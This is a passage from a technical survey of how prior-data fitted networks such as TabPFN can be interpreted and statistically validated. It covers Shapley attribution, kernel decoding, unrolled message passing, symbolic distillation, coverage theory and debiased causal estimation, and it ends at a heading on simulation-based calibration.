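With 256 context rows, 128 queries, 50 subsets and 10 copies, filling in takes about 16.4 million comparisons and deleting takes 4.9 million. With two copies, filling in takes only 3.3 million but is less precise. In tests on three datasets with six features each, Rundel and colleagues found that deleting almost always came closer to the exact Shapley values for the same amount of computation. However, those exact values were based on retraining, and filling in estimates a different quantity when features are correlated.

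Suppose column B is a copy of column A, the outcome equals A, and a predictor given both columns uses only A. The average prediction is 0, and in one case A and B are both 4.

| Method | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, deleting | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value, filling in | 4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 0 | 0 |

If A is deleted, a predictor given only B would also return 4, so the columns share the credit. If A is instead filled in with values from other rows, the average prediction is 0, so B gets no credit. Leave-one-covariate-out scores measure how much the prediction error rises when one feature is missing, and here removing either column would not raise it because the other can replace it. Filling in describes the function obtained from the full table, while deletion describes what the network does with smaller tables. Deletion therefore also samples the rule,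 though only at a few closely related datasets.

Leave-one-covariate-out normally takes too much computation for a large transformer because the model must be retrained for every feature. With TabPFN, it takes one extra pass per feature instead. Rundel and colleagues also sped up partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature moves through a grid of values. They put all the artificial queries into one pass, so the network processes the context only once.

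### Later work on attribution

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares deletion with two alternatives. One keeps the full context and marks the absent features as missing in the query. The other also adds blocks of rows with missing values to the context, so that the network has examples of each pattern. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley value calculation into the network, which returns attributions along with its predictions. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, SHAP values for TabPFN were large for the two informative features and negligible for the random ones. This result is reassuring, but the case was easy because the experimenters knew which features mattered.

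*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model it is meant to explain. In the example with the copied column, a model that uses only A and one that uses only B make identical predictions on every row, so a method without access to the model could not distinguish them. The importance scores may still summarize the data sensibly.

Attribution scores also can't show what would happen if someone changed a feature. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with small causal systems in *FADO*. If X₁ affects the outcome only through X₂, X₁ adds little to a predictor that already uses X₂, so it gets a low SHAP score even though changing it would change the outcome. If the outcome causes X₁, X₁ gets a high score, but changing it wouldn't affect the outcome.

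FADO is a transformer that uses an observational table to estimate how intervening on each feature would affect the outcome. This effect is the change in the average outcome when someone moves the feature from −1 to +1 in standard units, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. On new simulated systems with linear effects, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a baseline that uses only each feature's correlation with the outcome. With hidden confounders, the correlations were 0.74 for FADO and 0.60 for the baseline.

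However, FADO is itself a learned estimator. Flaxman and colleagues prove that FADO's target rule is the posterior mean under its task distribution. If two causal systems produce the same observational data but have different effects, this rule gives an average of the two effects, weighted by the prior, even with an unlimited sample. FADO also describes the system that produced the data, so it doesn't explain the predictions of TabPFN or any other model.

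### How much a row matters

Researchers can delete rows as well as columns. Ridge regression through the origin with a penalty of 1 gives a slope of 1.0 for the points (1, 2) and (2, 2). Without (1, 2) the slope is 4/5, and without (2, 2) it is still 1.0, so deletion gives influences of 0.2 and 0.

An alternative to deleting a row is to give it a weight wᵢ in the sums Σxᵢyᵢ and Σxᵢ² and compute how the slope changes as the weight moves away from 1. The derivative here is (xᵢyᵢ − xᵢ²)/6, which is 1/6 for (1, 2) and 0 for (2, 2). It approximates the effect of deletion without a new fit for each row. The derivative of the slope with respect to the outcome yᵢ is xᵢ/6, so an error in the second outcome changes the slope twice as much as an equal error in the first, even though deleting the second point leaves the slope unchanged.

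For TabPFN, measuring the effect of deleting a row takes one extra forward pass. Reweighting a row is harder because the network has no input for weights, and copying the row is an unreliable substitute when the attention layers don't preserve the number of copies. Rundel and colleagues also compute the gradient of the prediction error with respect to a row's values, which measures how sensitive the error is to small changes in those values.

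Deleting one row at a time underestimates the contribution of rows that have near-duplicates. Data Shapley avoids this by averaging each row's contribution over many subsets of the other rows. Rundel and colleagues used it to choose 512 of 3,072 rows as context. They drew about 9,200 random subsets, ran TabPFN on each, and fitted a linear model that attributed the prediction errors to the rows. Compared with random contexts of the same size, the chosen rows raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by an average of 0.57%, 1.52% and 3.3% on three datasets.

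The datasets were picked from those where earlier work suggested that choosing the context would help. The gains show that the ranking of the rows was useful, but not that each row's value was accurate.

### Turning activations into a kernel

An explicit substitute goes further than attribution because it can make its own predictions. Sharma and colleagues, who found that PFNs encode the frequency of a signal, built one called the Filter Bank Decoder. It takes a PFN's activations on one dataset and returns a kernel for a Gaussian process.

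The decoder relies on Bochner's theorem, which applies to stationary kernels, those that depend only on the distance τ between two inputs. According to the theorem, every continuous stationary kernel is the Fourier transform of a non-negative spectral density S(ω), which gives the share of the variation at each frequency ω (strictly, a measure, which can include single sharp frequencies):

k(τ) = ∫ S(ω) exp(2πiωτ) dω.

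A bump in S at frequency μ with width σ, together with its mirror image at −μ, becomes a damped cosine, the building block in the earlier example of a yearly cycle. Any set of bumps with positive heights therefore gives a valid kernel. The decoder works in six steps:

1. Run the context through the PFN, whose weights stay frozen, and collect its final activations and its encoding of the outcomes.
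2. Condense them into one vector.
3. For each of 50 frequency bins, output the probability that the bin is active, with a position and a width for its peak.
4. Build a spectral density from the bins whose probability exceeds a threshold.
5. Convert the density into a kernel with Bochner's theorem.
6. Use the kernel for ordinary Gaussian process regression on the context.

For a wave of 2 cycles per second, the bin near 2 becomes active and the kernel is a slowly damped cosine that repeats every half second. Sharma and colleagues trained the decoder on simulated functions with known spectral densities.

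The theorem on rescaled functions implies that the standardized outcomes of a single function contain information about the positions and widths of the peaks but not about the kernel's overall scale. The decoder then estimates the scale as Σyᵢ²/tr(K), where tr(K) is the sum of the unscaled kernel's variances at the observed inputs. This estimate is unbiased if the kernel has the right shape and the outcomes contain no noise.

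The version for single functions also gives every active bin the same weight, which discards their relative strengths. With many independent functions from the same process, the weights become identifiable too, and a second version of the decoder estimates them.

To check that the decoder reads the kernel from the network, Sharma and colleagues gave it activations from a PFN with random weights. For smooth functions, the mean squared error of the decoded kernel rose from 0.006 to 0.519. But they had trained the decoder only on the original network's activations, so it would probably have failed on any network that arranges the information differently. The test therefore shows that the decoder depends on the activations it receives, but doesn't show that random activations lack the information. A version of the decoder trained directly on the raw data was about as accurate, although two of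 its three training runs failed.

The table compares the decoded kernel's predictions with those of the PFN it came from, using 50 context points. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| True kernel | PFN | Decoded kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (RBF) | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| Periodic | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Smooth × periodic | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| One spectral peak | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Four spectral peaks | 0.62 | 1.5 |

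Decoding the kernel took 0.0036 seconds per dataset, including the pass through the PFN. Deep kernel learning and random Fourier features, which refit a kernel for every dataset, took 0.92 and 0.76 seconds and had errors of a similar size. In a search for the maximum of an unknown function, Sharma and colleagues called the PFN once and then used only the decoded kernel. The final results were close to those of a Gaussian process given the true kernel family.

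None of this establishes that the PFN computes with a kernel. The decoder itself includes learned steps, and the PFN predicts better than the decoded kernel in every row of the table, so its predictions must use something that the kernel leaves out. Sharma and colleagues describe the decoder as a diagnostic tool and have demonstrated it on only one of their networks.

### Networks built around a known algorithm

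Designers can avoid part of this problem by choosing most of the algorithm before training. An unrolled network has one layer for each iteration of a known algorithm, and training fills in the parts that depend on the data. (Li and Yang's recurrent estimator, which repeatedly corrects its current estimate, is a relative.)

Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, study compressed sensing. The task is to recover an unknown vector x from noisy measurements y = Ax + noise, where A is a known matrix and there may be fewer measurements than unknowns. Their starting point is approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate x̂ and a residual v and repeats three operations:

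- r = Aᵀv + x̂
- x̂ = f(r), applied to each entry separately
- v = y − Ax̂ + a correction based on the previous residual

In large problems, the correction makes each entry of r behave like the true entry plus Gaussian noise with some variance τ². The best f is then the posterior mean of one number given one noisy reading, as in the workshop example. If the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, this mean is tanh(r/τ²). The algorithm with these functions is called Bayes AMP, and it requires knowing the prior.

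Karan and colleagues replace f in each layer with a small neural network and train the layers one after another on example signals. They prove that, as the problem grows, the trained network reaches the mean squared error of Bayes AMP, up to a training error that can be made arbitrarily small with more neurons, samples and training steps. They assume that A has independent Gaussian entries and that the entries of x are independent draws from one sufficiently well-behaved distribution.

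The theorem covers the training process as well as the existence of suitable weights, but it gives no useful error bound for a realistic network. The bound multiplies the training error by a factor that contains 1/σ⁷, where σ² is the noise variance, and raises this factor to the power of the number of layers plus one. One experiment used 15 layers and σ² = 0.00002, which makes 1/σ⁷ alone about 3 × 10¹⁶ before taking the sixteenth power. "Optimal" also needs qualification, because researchers only conjecture that Bayes AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, and it may be less accurate than the true posterior mean.

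The experimental results were much better than the bound. With 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and about a tenth of the entries nonzero, the network's normalized error was −44.93 decibels, compared with −45.33 for Bayes AMP. The network's error was therefore about 10% larger, but both errors were very small. Graphs of the learned functions closely followed the optimal ones, and the functions also worked with new random matrices. The functions can be inspected this way because each has only two inputs, the entry of r and the estimated noise level. TabPFN doesn't allow this kind of inspection.

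When Karan and colleagues relaxed the design by also training a matrix in place of Aᵀ, the network was more accurate than Bayes AMP on small problems, and its advantage grew as the number of measurements fell from 200 to 100. This was possible because Bayes AMP is optimal only in the limit of large problems. But the trained matrix adds thousands of numbers that the original algorithm does not explain.

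### A formula distilled from a neural likelihood

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of outputs. The search combines operations such as addition, division and exponentials, keeps the expressions that fit well for their length, and varies them further. *SymTorch* (2026) provides a general tool for replacing parts of neural networks with such formulas. *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) uses a formula to replace a learned change of coordinates that makes parameters easier to infer. No study covered here replaces a whole learned estimator with a formula.

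The most detailed example is a neural likelihood, a network that takes one observation and a set of parameters and returns a log probability density. In *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods*, Fernandez and Li (2026) trained one for the diffusion decision model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model's parameters are the drift rate (v), half the distance between the boundaries (a), the relative starting point (z) and the part of the response time not spent on the decision (t). Fernandez and Li chose this model because its exact likelihood is known, so they could use it as a check.

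For a response time RT at the upper boundary, write τ = RT − t. One of the best formulas they found is

f = 1 − (τ/a) × [(D/τ − v)² + exp(z²)], with D = a² exp(−2z).

The squared term is smallest when v equals D/τ, so fast decisions indicate a high drift rate. A known approximation to the exact likelihood has the same form, but uses the actual distance from the starting point to the boundary, 2a(1 − z), in place of D. The two distances can differ considerably; when a = 1 and z = 0.5, D is 0.37 and the actual distance is 1. The formula therefore has a recognizable structure, but its parameters may not have quite their original meaning.

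On 60 simulated people with 1,000 trials each, this formula's estimates of v, a, z and t had correlations of 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for the neural likelihood. The formula's mean squared error against the network's log densities was 1.05, twice the median of all the formulas considered. Many formulas that fit the network more closely gave worse parameter estimates. When the search minimized squared error alone, only 1.2% of its formulas recovered all four parameters acceptably. Adding a reward for parameter recovery raised this share to 19.5%, but making the reward ten times larger reduced it to 2.1%.

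A high correlation doesn't show that estimates are the right size, because estimates that are all half their true size still correlate perfectly with the truth. On real data from 14 people, the 96 formulas whose fits converged typically gave almost the same ranking of drift rates as the exact likelihood, but the median spread between people was only 0.58 times as large as with the exact likelihood.

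The formula took 0.010 milliseconds to evaluate 1,000 trials, compared with 0.27 for the exact likelihood and 0.68 for an existing neural approximation. Fernandez and Li's neural likelihood took over a second, because it has to solve a differential equation.

The formula is fast, but its credible intervals aren't guaranteed to be calibrated, because it is not a normalized density (its exponential doesn't integrate to 1). It also depends heavily on the fastest responses, because t can't exceed any of them. Of 96 formulas tested, 81 recovered all four parameters when the data contained no fast guesses, 29 when 0.5% of the responses were fast guesses, and none when 2% were. Some of this fragility comes from the diffusion model itself, which assigns zero probability to any response faster than t.

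### When the substitute and the network disagree

A substitute used in place of the network can be analysed directly. With the decoded kernel held fixed, the Gaussian process formula gives the weight of every observation in a prediction. But the substitute introduces extra error, and any test of the network's accuracy or coverage has to be repeated on the substitute because the network's results don't apply to it.

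Someone who keeps using the network and consults the substitute as an explanation faces a different risk, which is that the substitute may agree with the network on average but differ on the case in question. In the workshop example, a formula fitted to a well-trained network's outputs would give about 5 for a reading of 10. That reading is far outside the training range, so the network's own answer could be almost anything.

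A substitute can also reproduce the network's mistakes. For the coin-flipping PFN that could not count, a formula fitted to its outputs on all-heads datasets would be a constant. This constant predicts the next flip less well than the target rule does, but it is the right formula for predicting the network's output.

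## What statistical validity requires and what has been proved

A user who cannot interpret a network's procedure could still rely on it if someone had proved that its estimates are accurate and its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. Nearly all the standard statistical definitions of such properties describe behavior over repeated datasets with the true parameter held fixed, whereas training averages over parameters drawn from the task distribution.

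Suppose an estimator returns θ̂ from n independent observations.

- **Consistency:** as n grows, the probability that θ̂ lies further than any chosen distance from the true θ goes to zero.
- **Asymptotic normality:** as n grows, the distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero.
- **Efficiency:** the variance of that normal distribution is 1/I(θ), the smallest that any well-behaved estimator can achieve. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ.

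For the workshop gauge, I(θ) is 1. If the workshop measures one rod n times, the mean of the readings has variance 1/n and is efficient. The median is also consistent and asymptotically normal, but its variance is about 1.57/n in large samples, so it needs about 57% more readings to match the mean's precision. With the N(0, 1) prior, the posterior mean is nx̄/(n + 1), where x̄ is the mean reading. The difference between the two, x̄/(n + 1), shrinks faster than the standard error, 1/√n, as n grows, so the posterior mean is also efficient.

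Coverage is defined at any sample size. Average coverage is the probability that an interval contains the parameter when the parameter is drawn from the task distribution and the data are also random. Fixed-parameter coverage is the same probability with the parameter held at one value and only the data random. The stated level of a confidence interval refers to fixed-parameter coverage.

### The coverage of a perfect network

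The rod's posterior after one reading, N(x/2, 1/2), has a standard deviation of 0.707, so the 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.96 × 0.707, or x/2 ± 1.386. A perfectly trained network would return this interval.

For a rod with a fixed θ, write the reading as x = θ + z, where z is the gauge's error and follows N(0, 1). The interval contains θ when |x/2 − θ| ≤ 1.386. Doubling both sides and substituting for x turns this into |z − θ| ≤ 2.772. The coverage is therefore

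Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. At θ = 0 this is 99.4%. At θ = 2 it is 78%, at θ = 3 it is 41%, and it goes to zero as θ moves further out. Averaged over rods from the task distribution it is exactly 95%, because every interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for its own reading. Coverage falls below 95% once θ is more than about 1.13 from zero, which is true of 26% of rods.

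More readings can fix this, but better training cannot, because the network already matches its target rule. With n readings, the interval becomes nx̄/(n + 1) ± 1.96/√(n + 1), and the same calculation gives the following coverage.

| True θ | 1 reading | 10 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 86% | 94% |

The table illustrates the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In a regular model with a fixed number of parameters and a prior that is positive and continuous around the true value, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate as the sample grows. Credible intervals therefore become confidence intervals in the limit for any such prior.

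Another way to get fixed-parameter coverage is to choose a target that has it by construction. *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference* (Kim and Zhai, 2026) trains a network to approximate such a target, called a possibility contour. The contour at θ is the probability that a new dataset generated with θ would fit θ no better than the observed dataset does. For the gauge, this is the chance of a reading at least as far from θ as x is. The values of θ with a contour of at least 0.05 form the gauge's usual confidence interval, x ± 1.96.

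Calculating a contour usually takes many simulations for each candidate θ. Kim and Zhai instead train a network to generate parameter values at which the contour exceeds a chosen level, and they can reuse it on new datasets from the same model. The coverage guarantee applies only to the exact contour. In simulations, they report coverage near the nominal level for the learned version, but they prove no bounds on its error, so changing the target does not remove the problem of approximation error.

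### Why classical proofs do not transfer to a set of weights

A proof that the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is efficient begins with the equation that defines it. At the maximum, the scores add up to zero: Σ s(xᵢ, θ̂) = 0, where the score s is the derivative of one observation's log likelihood with respect to the parameter. Expanding this equation around the true θ gives

√n(θ̂ − θ) ≈ I(θ)⁻¹ × (1/√n) Σ s(xᵢ, θ).

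The right-hand side is a scaled sum of independent terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with variance 1/I(θ). Each step relies on θ̂ being the solution to a known equation.

A trained network's output does not solve such an equation. One can differentiate the output with respect to the data, but one can infer little about other datasets from the derivatives at one dataset, and the proof requires a statement about nearly all datasets that a given θ could produce.

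A second problem is that consistency and efficiency describe how estimates behave as the sample size n grows without limit, while a network is usually trained on a limited range of sizes. Suppose a network always outputs the mean reading plus 0.01. With 100 readings the standard error is 0.1, so the extra 0.01 hardly matters. With a million readings the standard error is 0.001, so the extra 0.01 is ten standard errors, and a 95% interval around the estimate would almost never contain the truth. A learned estimator is efficient only if its approximation error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which generally means training a new and more accurate network as n grows.

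### From the posterior mean to maximum likelihood

Li and Yang get around the missing equation by comparing the network with an estimator that has one. In symbols, their recurrent architecture, Residual Recurrent Deep Sets, makes a first estimate and then corrects it:

- z₀ = ρ₀( (1/n) Σ φ₀(xᵢ) )
- zᵣ = zᵣ₋₁ + ρ( (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ, zᵣ₋₁), zᵣ₋₁ )

The functions φ₀, ρ₀, φ and ρ are small neural networks. Every correction uses the same φ and ρ, so extra corrections add no weights. The form copies a classical procedure called Fisher scoring, which moves an estimate z to

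z + I(z)⁻¹ × (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ, z).

For the gauge, the score of a reading is x − z and I is 1, so a single update from any starting point gives the mean reading. In more complex models, one update from a reasonable first estimate gives an estimate close enough to the MLE to be efficient.

In the first of the argument's three steps, Li and Yang choose weights by hand so that the small networks approximate the pieces of one Fisher scoring update. This constructed network comes close to the MLE at every fixed parameter in the interior of the allowed region. If its approximation error shrinks faster than 1/√n, the network is asymptotically normal and efficient at each of those parameters.

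They also show that the posterior mean is close to the MLE. Averaged over tasks, the squared distance between them is at most of order 1/n², while the MLE's squared error is of order 1/n. In the workshop, the average squared distance is 1/(n(n + 1)). With 100 readings, this is about 0.0001, while the squared error of the mean reading is 0.01.

The last step concerns training. The constructed network shows that the architecture contains a good approximation to the posterior mean, and training searches the architecture for the function closest to the posterior mean. The trained network F̂ therefore ends up near the MLE. With probability at least 1 − δ over the simulated training tasks, its average squared distance from the MLE is at most a constant times the sum of four terms:

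- (W[(log n)² + log(eM)] + log(3/δ))/M, for training on only M tasks a network with W weights
- ε², for the limits of the architecture
- (1 + J)/n², for the distance between the posterior mean and the MLE, where J measures how sharply the prior density varies
- the optimization error, which is how far the training loss ends above the lowest value the architecture allows

The trained network is efficient if the first, second and fourth terms all shrink faster than 1/n.

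### The assumptions and the cost

The theorem requires independent observations from a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters. The observations must lie in a bounded region, though an extension covers unbounded ones for the constructed network. The log density must be smooth in both the data and the parameter, and some average of the data must identify the parameter. The task distribution must have a smooth density that vanishes outside a bounded region. The normal prior in the workshop violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover that example, though the example still illustrates the argument.

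Let κ = (d_X + d)/r, where d_X is the dimension of one observation, d is the number of parameters and r measures the smoothness of the log density. The theorem requires the number of weights to grow like n^(κ/2)(log n)^(κ+1) and the number of training tasks to grow like n^(κ/2+1)(log n)^(κ+4). If the density and the first estimate are analytic, which is a stronger condition, these rates fall to (log n)^(d_X+d+1) for weights and n(log n)^(d_X+d+5) for tasks.

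With one-dimensional observations, one parameter and r = 2, κ is 1. The table shows how much these rates increase when the datasets grow from 100 to 10,000 observations.

| Condition | Weights | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth density | 40 times | 32,000 times |
| Analytic density | 8 times | 12,800 times |

These increases are steep, but the rates are upper bounds on what is needed, and a practical network may need much less. The rates also improve on earlier theory. According to Li and Yang, Rödder and colleagues in 2025 treated the whole dataset as one long input vector, and their sufficient conditions can require the number of training tasks to grow faster than exponentially with n.

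Li and Yang trained networks for linear and logistic regression with five coefficients, on datasets of 250 to 8,000 rows. For logistic regression with 250 rows, the network's mean squared error was about 32% below that of the MLE, probably because the posterior mean uses prior information. But with the network fixed at 100,000 weights, this advantage disappeared as the datasets grew, and the MLE was more accurate in both models at the larger sizes. The simulations agree with the theory in this respect, since the MLE's error keeps falling as 1/n and any remaining error in the network eventually exceeds it.

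### What can be checked for one trained network

The guarantee for fixed parameters applies to the constructed network, which nobody would use in practice. For the trained network, the theorem bounds an average over the task distribution, and Li and Yang point out that errors may be larger where the prior puts little probability. With 100 readings per rod, an average squared distance from the MLE of 0.0001 would allow the trained network's estimate to differ from the MLE by 0.32, or about three standard errors, on one rod in a thousand. For those rods, an interval around the network's estimate would usually miss the true value, however many times the workshop remeasured them.

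The bound also cannot be computed for a particular network, because the theorem does not give a value for its constant and the optimization error is unknown. We know the loss that training reached, but not the lowest loss the architecture could have reached. The theorem analyses a network with one correction step, while the experiments mostly used twelve. So the theorem explains why a sufficiently large and well-trained network should be efficient on most tasks, but nobody can use it to certify a particular trained network.

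A user can simulate new tasks and measure the network's average error, or its distance from the MLE in models where the MLE is available. This test requires no theorem and applies to the network actually in use, but the results cover only the parameter values and sample sizes that the user tries.

Li and Yang prove further results, again distinguishing constructed from trained networks. They relate the posterior probabilities of a fixed list of models to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a classical score that penalizes each extra parameter. When the data come from a fixed distribution under which the candidate models can be told apart, the constructed network's chance of choosing the wrong model falls roughly as 1/√n. The bound for the trained network holds only on average over tasks. If none of the candidate models is correct, the results cover only the constructed network.

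They also cover intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the rows of a dataset many times and passes each resample through the network. The theorem needs extra limits on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. No such theorem exists yet for networks that output a posterior directly. Li and Yang list as an open question how accurately a network must learn the centre and spread of a posterior before its credible intervals have correct coverage in large samples.

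### Datasets larger than those in training

A network trained on datasets of n₀ rows may fail on much larger ones. Li and Yang propose cutting a large dataset of n rows into blocks of n₀ rows and averaging the estimates. They prove that the average matches the MLE on the full data only if n grows more slowly than n₀².

Averaging reduces the blocks' random errors but not their shared bias towards zero. In the workshop example, with blocks of ten readings, each block's posterior mean is 10/11 of the block's average. The average of these posterior means is therefore 10/11 of the overall mean, however many blocks there are. For a rod with θ = 3, the estimate approaches 2.73 as blocks are added, so it isn't even consistent.

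When a PFN predicts an outcome from a large context, its error splits similarly into bias and variance. If replacing one of the n context rows can change the prediction by at most c/n, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds the prediction's variance by c²/(2n), which goes to zero as n grows. Each row's influence is plausibly this small because attention averages over rows.

Bias goes to zero only if the prediction also becomes more local. Suppose the outcome equals x², and a rule predicts its value at x = 0 by averaging the outcomes of all rows in a window from −0.5 to 0.5. If the inputs are spread evenly, the correct value is 0, but extra rows bring the average closer to 0.083. The window has to narrow as the number of rows n grows, but slowly enough that it still contains many rows.

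A single attention layer cannot narrow its window indefinitely if its scores stay within fixed bounds. When all scores lie between −B and B, the largest weight is at most e^(2B) times the smallest, so distant rows always keep some influence. Several layers together can narrow the window further. Zheng and colleagues found that TabPFN followed faster variation with 4,096 context points than with 64. Its predictions therefore become more local over that range, but this doesn't establish that the bias would keep shrinking with more context.

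### When the task distribution favours weak confounding

Even a large amount of data can fail to outweigh the prior when the unknowns are whole functions, although the table of coverage for the rods suggests otherwise. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies an important case, using PFNs to estimate an average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received a treatment and if nobody did.

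Suppose half of the patients in a hospital are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Without treatment, severe patients score 6 on a recovery scale and mild patients score 10. Treatment adds 2 points for everybody. Treated patients then average 8.8 and untreated patients 9.2. The raw difference is −0.4 although the treatment effect is +2, because severity confounds the comparison by influencing both the treatment and the outcome. Melnychuk and colleagues measure confounding as the true effect minus the raw difference, which is 2.4 here.

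A statistician can remove the confounding if the data record severity and every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. One method, the plug-in estimate, fits an outcome model that predicts the score from severity and treatment, then averages the predicted difference between treatment and no treatment over all patients. This estimate is sensitive to smoothing in the outcome model. If smoothing removes a tenth of the effect of severity, the estimated treatment effect includes part of the difference between mild and severe patients and drops from 2 to 1.76.

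A task distribution can make such smoothing systematic. When a program draws the outcome function and the treatment probabilities separately, they seldom depend strongly on the same covariates, so most simulated datasets have little confounding. Melnychuk and colleagues sampled 512 datasets of 10,000 rows each from the task distributions of TabPFN and of two causal PFNs, CausalPFN and CausalFM. TabPFN's task distribution contains no treatments, so they added treatment assignments in a similar style. Confounding was highly concentrated around zero in all three.

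The consequence is called prior-induced confounding bias. With a very general prior, the bias may never vanish. With smooth functions it may vanish, but more slowly than 1/√n, which makes the intervals invalid. Suppose the bias is n^(−1/4) and the standard error is n^(−1/2). With 10,000 patients, the bias is 0.1, or ten standard errors. With 100 million patients, it falls to 0.01, but that is a hundred standard errors. The coverage of the intervals therefore goes to zero, even though the estimate is consistent.

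This argument concerns what can happen, and samples from the task distributions support it. Melnychuk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the size of the bias for a given PFN. If the task distribution includes enough strongly confounded datasets, the plug-in estimate can still be consistent.

### The one-step correction

The remedy also uses the propensity score π(x), the probability that a patient with covariates x receives the treatment. Write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. For each patient, the corrected estimate computes

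μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + w × (observed outcome − predicted outcome),

where w is 1/π(x) for a treated patient and −1/(1 − π(x)) for an untreated one. It then averages the results over all patients.

The worst outcome model for the hospital ignores severity and predicts 8.8 for every treated patient and 9.2 for every untreated one. Its plug-in estimate is therefore 8.8 − 9.2 = −0.4. The table shows what the second term adds.

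| Patients | Share of all | w | Prediction error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Mild, treated | 0.1 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Severe, untreated | 0.1 | −5 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| Mild, untreated | 0.4 | −1.25 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 2. So a correct propensity score makes up for a bad outcome model.

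When both models contain errors, the remaining bias behaves like the product of the two errors. If each error shrinks as n^(−1/3), which is slower than 1/√n, their product shrinks as n^(−2/3), which is faster than 1/√n. This estimator is called augmented inverse probability weighting, and it is efficient under standard conditions.

Melnychuk and colleagues apply the same correction to every draw from a Bayesian posterior and give the patients random weights to represent sampling error. Building on a theorem by Yiu and colleagues, they show that the corrected posterior approaches the normal distribution of the efficient estimator, so its credible intervals have correct coverage in large samples. The main condition is that √n times the product of the two errors goes to zero across nearly all posterior draws. The outcomes and propensity scores must also satisfy bounds, and the drawn functions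 must not be too flexible.

The theorem applies to any Bayesian method that meets these conditions. Nobody has proved that TabPFN does, and Melnychuk and colleagues could check the main condition only by simulation.

### Martingale posteriors

The correction needs random draws of the whole functions μ₁, μ₀ and π, but a PFN returns only a separate predictive distribution for each new patient. These distributions mix uncertainty about the average outcome with ordinary variation between patients, and they do not show how errors for different patients are related.

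A martingale posterior recovers the missing uncertainty by simulating future data:

1. Draw a new observation from the current predictive distribution.
2. Add it to the dataset and update the predictive distribution.
3. Repeat many times, then compute the quantity of interest from the final distribution.
4. Run the whole simulation again from the original data to get another draw.

The spread of the results reflects how much the unseen data could still change the answer. For this to work, the predictions should satisfy the martingale property, which means that the next prediction, averaged over the possible values of the simulated observation, equals the current one.

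For a coin with a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads after one head is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as required. The PFN that can't count flips gives the same prediction after any unbroken run of heads. If that prediction is 2/3 and a tail still lowers it to 1/2, the average becomes 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61, so simulated flips would lower its prediction on average without any new real data.

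Exact Bayesian prediction always has the martingale property, and applying the method to it reproduces the ordinary posterior. Checking for the property therefore tests internal coherence, not coverage. For example, the exact posterior for the rods satisfies the property but covers the true value only 41% of the time at θ = 3.

According to Melnychuk and colleagues, earlier work found that PFNs often violate the property, so errors can build up over repeated updates. Running a large network for every update is also slow. They therefore use TabPFN only for the first predictive distribution, then update it with a copula, a fixed formula that shifts the distribution towards each simulated observation. Each posterior uses 100 updates and 100 draws.

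### How well the correction worked

Melnychuk and colleagues checked the theorem's main condition on simulated data with 25 covariates, where they knew the true functions. The estimated error term fell as the training data grew to about 5,000 rows, then rose. They attribute the rise to TabPFN's poor estimates of propensity scores close to 0 or 1. The condition requires the term to go to zero, so the experiment suggests that TabPFN satisfies it only approximately. They recommend current PFNs mainly for medium-sized datasets.

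On simulated data with strong confounding, the corrected posteriors were often the closest to the efficient estimator's distribution. The results were less clear on 77 benchmark datasets from a 2016 causal inference competition, each with 4,802 rows and 82 covariates. The table shows how often a corrected version came first, summed over the two copula settings tested. The percentages in brackets are the rates expected if all versions were equally good, given the number of corrected and uncorrected versions compared.

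| Outcome model | Closest to the efficient distribution | Best calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 71% (50%) | 57% (50%) |
| CausalPFN, temperature 0.5 | 46% (67%) | 69% (67%) |
| CausalPFN, temperature 0.1 | 60% (67%) | 68% (67%) |

The correction clearly brought TabPFN closer to the efficient estimator, but the improvement in calibration was small and based on only ten runs per dataset. CausalPFN gained nothing on either measure. Melnychuk and colleagues suggest that it needed less correction because its training data included the outcomes under both treatments and the confounding in these datasets resembled that in its task distribution. Counts of wins don't show how large the differences were, so a corrected version that lost may have been almost as good as the winner.

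## Testing a trained estimator with simulated data

None of the theorems described so far guarantees the coverage of a particular trained network. But anyone with the simulator can check it by generating datasets with known parameters and counting how often the network's uncertainty regions contain those parameters. These tests take little compute because a learned estimator needs only one pass per dataset.

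### Simulation-based calibration

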